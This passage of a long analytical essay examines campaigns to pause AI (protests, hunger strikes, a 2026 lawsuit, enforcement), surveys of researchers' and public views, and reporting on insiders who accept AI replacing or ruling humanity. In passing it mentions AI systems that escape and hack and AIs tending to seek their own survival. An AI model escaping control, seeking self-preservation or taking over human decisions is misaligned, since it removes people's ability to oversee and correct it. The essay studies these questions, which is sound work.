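A company that offered better safety research would therefore address the objections of only some of these campaigners. The October statement covers the first two grounds by requiring scientific consensus and public support.

### Protests, hunger strikes and violence

PauseAI campaigns mostly by lawful means. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* describes the group's mission as creating a "global constituency" with enough political influence to win an international pause.

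Stop AI also breaks the law deliberately, and police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. It hopes to get 3.5% of Americans, or about 12 million people, to join peaceful protests. The figure comes from research that found that campaigns against governments very often won when they mobilised that share of the population. Bringing down a ruler is a different task from changing one policy in a country and then in its rivals, so the figure is a weak guide to how many protesters Stop AI needs.

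In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's London office. Trazzi made the fairly modest demand that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers also stopped. People can make great sacrifices for conditional demands like this one, so a hunger strike does not show that the striker would refuse to compromise.

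The most serious alarm about violence involved Sam Kirchner, another Stop AI co-founder. According to the encyclopedia article *Stop AI*, one of the group's leaders said Kirchner punched him in late 2025 during a disagreement about the organisation, then disappeared. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because it and the police feared he might be planning violence. The article reports no attack on the company.

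Stop AI expelled Kirchner. It had promised never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who did, reasoning that peaceful movements succeed about twice as often as armed ones. This is a sensible reason, but a member who decides that peaceful protest has failed could reject it. Stop AI's proposal says criminal records won't matter "if we're all dead", and a few people may use the same reasoning to justify more serious crimes than blocking a door.

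MIRI's proposals allow for force, but only by governments. In a March 2023 essay for TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that the rest of humanity should step in because AI researchers felt unable to stop by themselves. The draft treaty would permit sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions.

### The November 2026 lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) lists the nonprofits as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They also want to bar AI systems from autonomously researching more capable ones, according to *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*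 (EconoTimes, 2026).

The nonprofits rely on a California law against unfair competition, which lets a court stop a business from acting unlawfully. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including building AGI or superintelligence and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. Their evidence includes executives' statements, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

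A judge will probably find it easier to act on past hacking than on a forecast of extinction, so the title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks, not superintelligence. To show that they were harmed themselves, the nonprofits say they had to divert money and staff from other work.

How an order would end depends on the judge's reasons for granting it. If the judge granted it because current systems escape and hack, a company could ask the court to lift the order once it had fixed them. If the judge found that building AGI is unlawful in itself, no safety measure would be enough to lift the order, and the companies would need the law to change.

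Bot Mutiny describes a separate lawsuit that makes the opposite complaint, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. A court order or a new law could spare the companies this dilemma, because they would be obeying the state instead of making a deal among themselves.

### What a halt would cost

A halt would delay cures and other benefits. PauseAI and MIRI would limit this loss by exempting narrow systems, such as image recognition that diagnoses cancer. Under the draft treaty, a two-thirds vote of the council could also permit larger training runs for medicine. These exemptions would save some lives, but an AI that could do the work of a thousand biologists might need the general abilities that the treaty would forbid. Scher and colleagues accept that people would lose benefits and argue that racing ahead is worse.

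*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggests a less disruptive course, in which countries agree now to pause later if the risk becomes unacceptable. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Once a company has trained a model that can do most AI research, inspectors would have to control how people use it as well as what models they train. Such a model could arrive soon. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%.

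### Whether governments could enforce it

Large data centres would be fairly easy for inspectors to find because they use a lot of power and thousands of specialised chips, but ideas are much harder to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, but leaves open which research to forbid. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats how best to respond to a violation as an open question.

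MIRI proposes monitoring people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. In the draft treaty, they suggest interviewing those who have worked on restricted topics and monitoring their jobs and whereabouts. This might work, but it would heavily burden people who had broken no law when they did the research.

It also strengthens the objection that a halt would give governments too much power. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. The comparison is fair if those are the only two outcomes, but someone who expects AI to spread among many competing companies will worry more about the power given to inspectors.

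### Rival states

If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every country to join, and think leaders would agree once they understood that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten them too. They admit the political will doesn't exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which that will emerges after countries have to shut down a dangerous AI and treat the episode as a "warning shot".

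Stop AI would start in the United States and then help people in China and Russia peacefully resist their governments. It has "faith" that people there will want the same thing, but this would do little to reassure an American official deciding whether to stop first. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* offers a better reason for hope, which is that President Xi Jinping has said AI must be "secure and controllable", although a leader can say this and still want to win the race.

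The draft treaty's last resort, a limited strike on a country's AI hardware, is also its most dangerous part. Members would agree not to treat such a strike as an act of aggression, but a country that refused to join would have made no such promise. If that country had nuclear weapons, an attack on its data centres could start a nuclear war.

Christiano uses the worry about rivals to argue for a pause. If China can steal whatever American companies discover, every improvement those companies make now also helps China, so they gain little by hurrying. This argument could persuade someone who cares only about beating China, but it would no longer apply once the companies had fixed their security.

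## Surveys of AI researchers, company staff and the public

Whether a pause could work depends partly on how many people in the AI field would resist one, and why. Several large surveys cover how fast researchers want AI to develop and what worries them about it, but no published survey seems to have asked AI insiders whether AI should replace humanity, govern it or merge with it.

### How fast researchers want AI to develop

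The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published in six leading conferences and journals, about 15% of those contacted. According to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*, about 35% wanted AI to develop faster, about 35% wanted it to develop more slowly and 27% were happy with the current pace. 15.6% wanted "much faster" progress, three times as many as wanted "much slower". These answers were relative to the pace in 2023, so someone who wanted faster progress then could want slower progress now without having changed their mind about how fast AI should develop.

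University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey between 20 June and 22 July 2024, emailing 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, is the main analysis and covers 4,260 responses. Asked whether "AI should be developed as quickly as possible", about four in ten respondents said it should not and 29% said it should, according to early UCL results reported by Tech Brew (2025).

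The researchers in the UCL survey sound more cautious than those in the AI Impacts survey, but this may be because the UCL question was more extreme. Someone who would like AI to develop a bit faster can still object to "as quickly as possible". The 29% who agreed with the statement are also not all accelerationists. The statement doesn't mention harms, so some of them may have assumed that "possible" meant "possible without hurting anyone".

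The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked 475 respondents to choose between two priorities. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% preferred AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% preferred "the direct pursuit of AGI". This is weaker evidence of caution than it appears, because people who want acceptable risks can disagree about which risks are acceptable. Marc Andreessen, for example, could choose the first option and insist that the risks are already acceptable. Some respondents may also have rejected the second option because AGI seemed a poor research target rather than a dangerous one, since 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it.

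Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave people a wider range of answers. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses (10%). The survey asked when people should build AGI, defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents could answer never, "eventually, but not soon" or "soon, but not as fast as possible", or they could favor developing more powerful systems as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, and apparently 36% of them wanted rapid development. But Field's averages for each group are consistent with a sample of only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry, so the 36% would be five people.

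Opinion may have shifted since 2023, when only about 35% of AI researchers wanted any slowdown. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The comparison is rough, because a researcher who works on medical imaging might want to slow down frontier AI but not AI in general. The new figure also includes both people who want a slightly slower pace and people who want a halt, so it is only an upper limit on the share of respondents who want a halt.

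### How wording changes the answer

In January 2024, headlines reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, a figure from the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey as possibly biased towards alarm. When UCL asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk.

These results are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here. O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as a corrective to AI safety researchers' focus on speculative risks, but the figure partly reflects how they sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety problems (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential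 risk gives up to 12%, depending on how many answers fell into more than one category. At 12%, the combined category would be larger than malicious use, the largest single category at 10.6%. But the categories about people using AI badly could also be merged, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that these covered nearly a quarter of responses.

Survey results also depend on how catastrophe is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so an expert could expect several such catastrophes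 without expecting anything close to a million deaths.

In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but reporting only one of the figures would be misleading.

None of these questions would identify a successionist. Someone who wants AI to replace humanity might put the chance of extinction at 50% and welcome it, but would appear in the results as a pessimist. The AI Impacts question is also ambiguous. It covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and a handoverist who expects people to live happily under AI rule might or might not count that as severe disempowerment.

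Newer surveys of experts have mostly asked only for predictions. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a recurring panel predicted when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, said 2028, and the public said 2037. These predictions don't show whether respondents welcome or dread AI reaching this level.

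### The nearest questions to succession and handover

In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether AGI is inevitable, a question fairly close to the beliefs behind handover. 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The question left AGI undefined, so some respondents may have had in mind a competent office assistant and others a system with godlike abilities.

People can also agree that AGI is inevitable without welcoming it. Richard Sutton would probably agree with UCL's statement, but so would people in Dean Ball's "silent consensus" who dislike the prospect. A campaigner who thinks AGI is inevitable unless governments act might even agree.

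Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Perhaps they saw no point in delaying something that would happen anyway, or perhaps people who want AGI find it easier to believe it is coming. But they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable). One would expect both results if belief in inevitability mostly reflects how powerful people think AI will become.

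Field's survey asked about a belief that successionists need, that some AIs, now or in the future, may be "moral patients", beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. 57% of respondents agreed and 21% disagreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 4.29, compared with 3.29 for academics and 3.21 for people in industry. In this tiny sample, safety researchers were also the group that most firmly rejected the idea that catastrophic risks are overstated, with an average of 1.57. It would be a mistake to count them as successionists, because people can care about the welfare of AIs without wanting AIs to be in charge.

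Field's results suggest that support for the option "We should never build AGI" often rests on a forecast, although the wording sounds absolute. People who chose it tended to disagree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", averaging 1.8, compared with 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon. If people in the "never" group came to believe that AIs could always be turned off, some of them might change their answer. However, people also adopt beliefs that suit conclusions they have already reached, and a single survey can't show whether the belief or the conclusion came first.

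Field concludes that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Most of the statements in the survey were about facts, which may be why the disagreement appears to be factual. The survey could hardly have found a split over whether humanity ought to be replaced. Part of the disagreement may also come from unfamiliarity. Sixty-three percent of respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such concepts. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may read more about them.

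A survey about handover would have to separate what people expect from what they want. It could describe a future in which AI makes every important decision and ask respondents how likely it is, how good it would be, and whether they would accept it if the only alternative were a permanent ban on superintelligence. The man who told Ruxandra Teslo that benevolent AI rule was not his preferred outcome might answer "likely", "not very good" and "yes". Succession and uploading would need separate questions, since someone can want one and reject the other.

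### What the public wants

Americans have been asked who should be in charge more often than AI insiders have. In November 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research surveyed about 2,000 Americans and found that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. The opposition to legal rights fits the earlier finding that Americans thought it fairly acceptable to shut down an AI that says it is conscious.

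The other 32% are not all handoverists. Some were probably undecided, and others may have been happy for an AI to make certain major decisions, such as how to land a plane in fog, but wanted people to control everything else. The 68% could also include people who would allow some exceptions. To find out how many of them hold human control sacred, a pollster would have to add "however great the benefits" to the question, as Baron and Spranca did.

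Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% held this view, 27% said the pace was about right and only 8% said it was too slow. Labow (2026), writing for the polling centre in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten adults think the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half gave as much importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, which are two of the accelerationists' favourite arguments.

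A September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted slower AI development but not a halt. In June, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, had asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. According to AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), they preferred mandatory safety standards to an outright ban by 66% to 13%, but preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 20%.

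Support for a ban rose from 13% to 63% when the alternative changed. Both figures are accurate, and a campaigner could use the larger one to claim that most voters want to ban AI. The smaller figure is a better measure of firm commitment, because someone who thinks nobody has the right to build the technology should choose the ban both times. Most of the 63% evidently saw the ban as second best, and most voters already seem to prefer a compromise.

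The public and AI researchers disagree more about AI's benefits than about its harms. In UCL's survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits equalled or outweighed the risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the public by Britain's Office for National Statistics, the figures were 57% and 28%. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. Promising cures may not be a good way to win support from people who don't expect AI to produce them.

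O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 40.9% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2% of the public. People who see both can more easily regard the choice as a tragic trade-off, and may be more willing to bargain over it.

### Who did not answer

Most of the researchers who received these surveys did not respond. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6% for the UCL survey, but this counts everyone who started it. Only 5.3% of those invited finished it. The analysis excluded people who had not clicked "yes" on the consent form, which left 4.3% of those invited.

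Suppose that 213 (5%) of the 4,260 people in the analysis had said that AI should replace humanity. The true share among all 99,516 people invited would be 0.2% if none of the other 95,256 agreed with them, and 95.9% if all of them did. The survey alone could not rule out any share between these two figures.

Neither extreme is believable, but the usual margin of error, which would be about 0.7 percentage points here, is far too small. It accounts for chance error in drawing a random sample, but not for the possibility that people with a particular view were more or less likely to answer.

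It is more useful to ask how different the people who answered would need to be. If people with the view were *r* times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share *p* would satisfy

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (1/*r*) × (0.05 / 0.95)

| How likely people with the view were to respond, compared with others | Share of everyone invited who held it |
|---|---|
| Four times as likely | 1.3% |
| Twice as likely | 2.6% |
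| Equally likely | 5.0% |
| Half as likely | 9.5% |
| A quarter as likely | 17.4% |

It is hard to guess which row fits successionists. Some might welcome the chance to explain their philosophy, while others would keep quiet, especially if they work for a company that promises customers that humans will stay in charge. Staff at frontier AI companies are also busy, and UCL offered them nothing for their time.

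Grace and colleagues checked the AI Impacts survey for nonresponse bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is mildly reassuring, but researchers can only compare groups using what they already know about the people who didn't reply, which doesn't include their opinions.

The list of people invited can distort the results even if everybody answers. UCL drew its list from published papers, and 77% of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations. At most about 980 worked for companies, a figure that includes people in government. Employees of frontier companies that keep their best ideas secret publish little, so this method will miss many of them. A 2026 survey asked 59 AI safety leaders about existential risk, the arrival of AGI and how their field should spend its resources. These people are influential within AI safety, but most chose that work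 because they already thought the risk was serious, so their answers reveal very little about the opinions of other AI researchers.

### Counting influence instead of heads

Even a perfect survey of AI researchers would give a doctoral student the same weight as the head of OpenAI. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, of whom 5% are successionists, and ten executives, of whom four are. A head count would put successionists at about 5%. If the executives had 80% of the influence over what the company builds, the influence-weighted share would be

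0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%

The 80% figure is invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real one, which would also vary by decision. Investors have a lot of say over whether a company can afford a new data centre but very little over how it trains a model to behave, which may depend on a small team that few outsiders have heard of.

Weighted averages don't work when one person can block an agreement. If a pause needs the consent of five chief executives, and each has an independent 10% chance of holding a view that rules it out, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. So a view that is quite rare among leaders could still block a voluntary pause. A pause imposed by law would not need every executive's consent, which is one reason public opinion matters even though the public doesn't build AI.

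In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the American government to help develop the tools needed to pace AI. The statement is valuable evidence that many insiders would like to have that option, but a petition records only the people who agree. Employees who did not sign might oppose pacing, dislike the wording, fear their managers or have never seen the statement.

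### Better ways to ask insiders

People's jobs are not a reliable guide to their beliefs. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a conditional pledge to pause, observes that many researchers are concerned about the race but continue to advance it. They may be reluctant to admit their concerns in a survey that their employer could see. A successionist might be just as reluctant to admit their views, for fear of alarming colleagues or embarrassing the company.

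A list experiment could estimate how many people hold a view they may not want to admit. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and show the first group four harmless statements, such as "I expect to work in AI five years from now" and "I prefer working from home". The second group sees the same four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "It would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity". Everyone reports how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. If the first group agrees with 2.00 statements on average and the second with 2.15, about 15% of the second group agrees with the sensitive one. Nobody can tell who these people are unless they agree with all five statements, so the researchers need to include at least one harmless statement that almost everyone will reject.

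This privacy requires a much larger sample. To estimate a share of 15% to within 5 percentage points, a survey that asked the question directly would need about 200 people. A list experiment would need about 6,100 if the number of statements people agree with typically differs from the average by about one. Choosing harmless statements so that nearly everyone agreed with exactly two of them could reduce that variation to 0.6, and about 2,200 people would then be enough. That might be feasible across several large companies if their managers allowed it, though the result would be a single percentage for all of them together. Asking another random group the same question directly would also show how much people hide.

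Surveys would account for influence better if they sampled people by role. Researchers could list the people who hold particular kinds of power, rather than emailing everyone who has written a paper. The list would include board members, executives, major investors, the heads of training and safety teams, and ordinary technical staff. Researchers would sample each group and report its answers separately, so that readers could decide how much weight to give each one. They could also put most of their effort into getting responses from the smallest and most powerful groups.

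Small surveys with high response rates are far more useful than another large survey with a low one. Suppose researchers identify 60 senior leaders, 45 of them respond and nine say they would accept AI replacing humanity. The true share among all 60 is then between 15%, if none of the other 15 would accept it, and 40%, if all of them would. This range is still wide, but it is far narrower than the 0.2% to 95.9% in the UCL example, even with about a hundredth as many responses.

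Anonymity is hardest to provide for the people whose views matter most. A list experiment with 45 people would be useless, because chance differences between the two groups would obscure the result. Even a direct question could expose someone if the published results showed that one of three investors agreed. Researchers would probably have to interview these leaders in confidence and publish only combined answers.

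## Interviews and first-hand reports from inside AI companies

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on confidential interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that could do the work of AI researchers. The interviews mostly covered what the researchers expect rather than what they want. Journalists and bloggers have heard insiders talk more openly about their hopes, but usually from a few people in unusual settings.

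### What 25 researchers told their interviewers

Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, and four others used to. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Field and colleagues call them leading researchers, though five of the 25 were doctoral students.

The team invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to talk. Seven participants came from a search for papers on subjects such as self-improving AI, eight from conference workshops, and ten from recommendations and personal contacts. Some of those contacts came from a training programme for AI safety researchers, which also funded the study. The team asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, which is a good way to collect different arguments. But people with a special interest in self-improving AI aren't typical of AI company staff, so the results can't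 show how common any opinion is there.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and had 14 main questions. Thirteen covered how AI might speed up AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what risks and rules might follow. The opening question, about the participant's own research, included "What is your motivation?" Field and colleagues report no results for it. They told participants they would delete the transcripts once the research was complete, so the answers may be lost. The answers might not have revealed much anyway, since someone who wants AI to govern the world could truthfully say they enjoy hard problems.

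The participants' fears are some indirect evidence of their aims. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In six interviews, people worried that whoever automated it first would gain too much power, and in six they worried about people losing their jobs or becoming irrelevant. Someone happy to hand control to AI would be less likely to raise that last worry. Fear of a rushed or secret transition is weaker evidence, because someone can have that fear and still want a careful transition that ends with AI in charge.

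The answers about red lines are more useful for judging whether these researchers would compromise. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit whose crossing should trigger a major response from developers or governments. Participants were divided, and the sceptics gave mostly practical reasons. They said a precise limit would miss the real danger, inspectors would struggle to check compliance, and enforcement might require authoritarian surveillance. None of the reported objections resembles Larry Page's view that restraining digital minds is wrong in itself. Almost everyone favoured transparency, for instance by making companies report how far they have automated their research. Most of this group therefore seem willing to compromise, at least when talking to interviewers who had no power to impose limits.

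Company researchers were more likely than academics to see a clear path to automated AI research, and they said their leaders encouraged them to discuss it. One doctoral student said academics who raise the subject risk looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Company participants also said "deep believers" often leave universities to join them. If so, the large surveys of AI researchers, whose respondents mostly work at universities, may understate how common unusual hopes for AI are inside the companies.

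### The Worthy Successor symposium

Daniel Faggella's events attract people who want to discuss aims. In his invitation to one at a San Francisco mansion, he said it would focus on "posthuman transition" rather than AGI that serves humanity forever, according to a report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. He later held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The journalist Sigal Samuel, who had agreed to name only the keynote speakers, described the symposium in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, May 2026).

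The guests included AI company staff and people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Some were transhumanists rather than successionists, and one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told Carson that he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

In his own talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame that humanity carries for now, and asked whether AI might carry it further. The audience applauded loudly. Later, a couple of dozen people went for drinks on a hotel balcony, where a biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge itself with people, after which someone should "take it off the leash". He expected only a select group of people to make it through the change. A researcher from a major AI company said that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with no humans surviving, because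 AIs have learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

If Samuel reported him accurately, at least one person inside a major AI company would accept human extinction. His remark doesn't show how many of his colleagues agree, and because of the reporting terms, readers can't tell whether he is a senior scientist or a new recruit.

He may not have entirely meant it either. In the interview that Qureshi summarised, the writer Jasmine Sun says that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley and that people gain status by building something disruptive. A researcher in that culture might exaggerate how calm he is about extinction to impress the other guests, but he might also be more honest over a drink than in a survey.

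Samuel writes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Faggella's remark to Carson suggests that its supporters are rare outside rooms like that one. Both could be right, because a rare view can have powerful supporters. Samuel also has a reason to stress the successionists' influence, since her article calls for a new kind of humanism to answer them, and that call is more urgent if they are powerful.

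### A niche view with influential supporters

David Price wrote a 2025 essay for The Wall Street Journal about people he calls the "Cheerful Apocalyptics", who don't mind if AI pushes humanity aside. In the extracts on Slashdot, he calls their view "a niche position in the AI world" but says it "includes influential believers".

Price became interested after seeing a post by Richard Sutton, and later asked Jaron Lanier how common such ideas were. Lanier, who works at Microsoft but was not speaking for the company, had been hearing at AI conferences that having children makes people too committed to the human species. He told Price that AI researchers regularly said this sort of thing at dinners and parties, though he thinks few people believe it.

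These two observations can both be true. Suppose one AI researcher in 20 wants AI to replace humanity. A dinner for ten randomly chosen researchers would include at least one such person 40% of the time, and a party of 50 would include at least one 92% of the time. If these people like to talk about the idea, people in the field will hear it often and may greatly overestimate how popular it is.

The influence of Price's best-known examples also varies. Sutton's Turing Award draws attention to his views but doesn't let him decide what a company builds. Page no longer runs Google, but when Price wrote, he and his co-founder Sergey Brin still held a majority of the shareholder votes at its parent company. But the evidence about Page is mainly an argument at a party ten years earlier, and doesn't show that he has used those votes to promote succession.

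### Teslo's estimate of support for handover

Ruxandra Teslo's impressions of San Francisco suggest that handover has far more supporters than succession. She writes that successionism doesn't seem common, though she has overheard people say it would be acceptable for everyone to disappear if something better took our place. Handover struck her as an "alarmingly common" vision of success, even among people who devote their careers to keeping humanity alive. She thinks they sincerely believe in it and aren't just promoting their products.

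Williams attributes a much more precise claim to Teslo: that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and that support is even higher inside the AI companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay, so the figure is presumably an impression from conversations and reading, not a count. Even if she had questioned 40 randomly chosen members and 14 had supported handover, the true share could easily be anywhere from 20% to 50%. The people a newcomer meets are also not a random sample, and she may remember the most startling conversations best.

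It is also unclear what counts as support. Teslo writes that many people see rule by a benevolent AI as "one of the better outcomes", but someone could say that while hoping for something else. The company employee who told her it was not his preferred outcome might or might not count as a supporter. If half of the people counted in the 30 to 40% are resigned to handover like him, only 15 to 20% want it.

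### The dispute over Anthropic

In November 2026, AI companies began to quarrel publicly over handover. Early in the dispute, Sam Altman told the DealBook Summit, a conference run by The New York Times, that gradually handing society's future to AI was a "terrible idea", according to Castro. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) also quotes him as saying that a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to give up all control in return. Alexandr Wang's post against handover followed on 22 November, after Anthropic's breakthrough on a famous mathematical problem. Neither man named Anthropic, but their companies, OpenAI and Meta, compete with it and would benefit if the public came to see it as the company that wants AI to rule.

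On 25 November Mills reported in Axios that surrendering some decisions to superintelligent AI was "a common view inside Anthropic". The article later describes a consensus "among some employees", a weaker claim that could be true of a dozen people. Mills cites unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and gives no numbers. Employees may hold the view without enthusiasm. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, wrote in September that he and others "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and people who fear that may settle for a benevolent ruler.

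Mills also cited a slide from several years ago that emerged during a lawsuit and described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The rest of her evidence came from Dario Amodei's remarks. In 2024 he predicted that AIs would lead research teams and give orders to people, and he imagined an economy in which AIs decide what to reward people for. In February 2026 he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. Most of these remarks were predictions or possibilities and don't establish what he wants.

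But the article also quotes Amodei as saying there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions than AI would. Someone who accepts worse results to keep people in charge values human control for its own sake, though Amodei said this of many cases, not all.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it should have more freedom in tasks such as driving or designing cancer drugs where that would save lives (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans (Constantin, 2026,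 *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

Amodei had strong reasons to deny the story whether or not it was true. Anthropic had gone public a week earlier, and its shares fell below their initial price that day. The Straits Times notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. It also contrasts his statement that "we may want limits" on AIs that build their own successors with Anthropic's filing for the share sale. There, the company said that Claude had written over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September and that each version speeds up development of the next. The denial is therefore poor evidence of Amodei's private views, but it gives critics a public commitment to hold him to.

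Axios stood by its report. The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested, because the main new claim was about Anthropic's employees, and Amodei denied holding the view himself. His staff could be as keen on handover as Mills's sources said even if he opposed it. But they do not all agree. According to Mowshowitz, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has rejected Dean Ball's claim that there is a "silent consensus" for handover.

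Mowshowitz dislikes handover but defended Amodei. He found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, and the closest thing to a counterexample he could find was a slide from a 2023 presentation, which he doubts the company fully approved. He also thinks the complaints in Axios from "top AI executives" largely reflect a line that OpenAI often promotes. Ball, whom Mills quotes as calling the view "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, works for OpenAI. A rival's interest in spreading the story is a good reason to check it but doesn't show that it is false.

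On 5 December Williams argued that the denial was not credible. He thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from "much more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders". He adds that the idea is mainstream among effective altruists, who have a lot of influence at the company. This is a better argument about Anthropic than about Amodei, because a chief executive can disagree with his colleagues and with a movement that influences them. Williams was also defending his own earlier position, since he had been arguing since October that handover was mainstream.

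Support for AI rule, or at least resignation to it, also exists outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who wrote that it is "easy to be against handoff in principle". In roon's view, organisations that commit themselves to AGI have done so well that others give more of themselves to AGI too, whatever their original goals. If so, an executive could sincerely oppose handoff and still run a company that brings it closer.

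## How believers have acted when compromise was on offer

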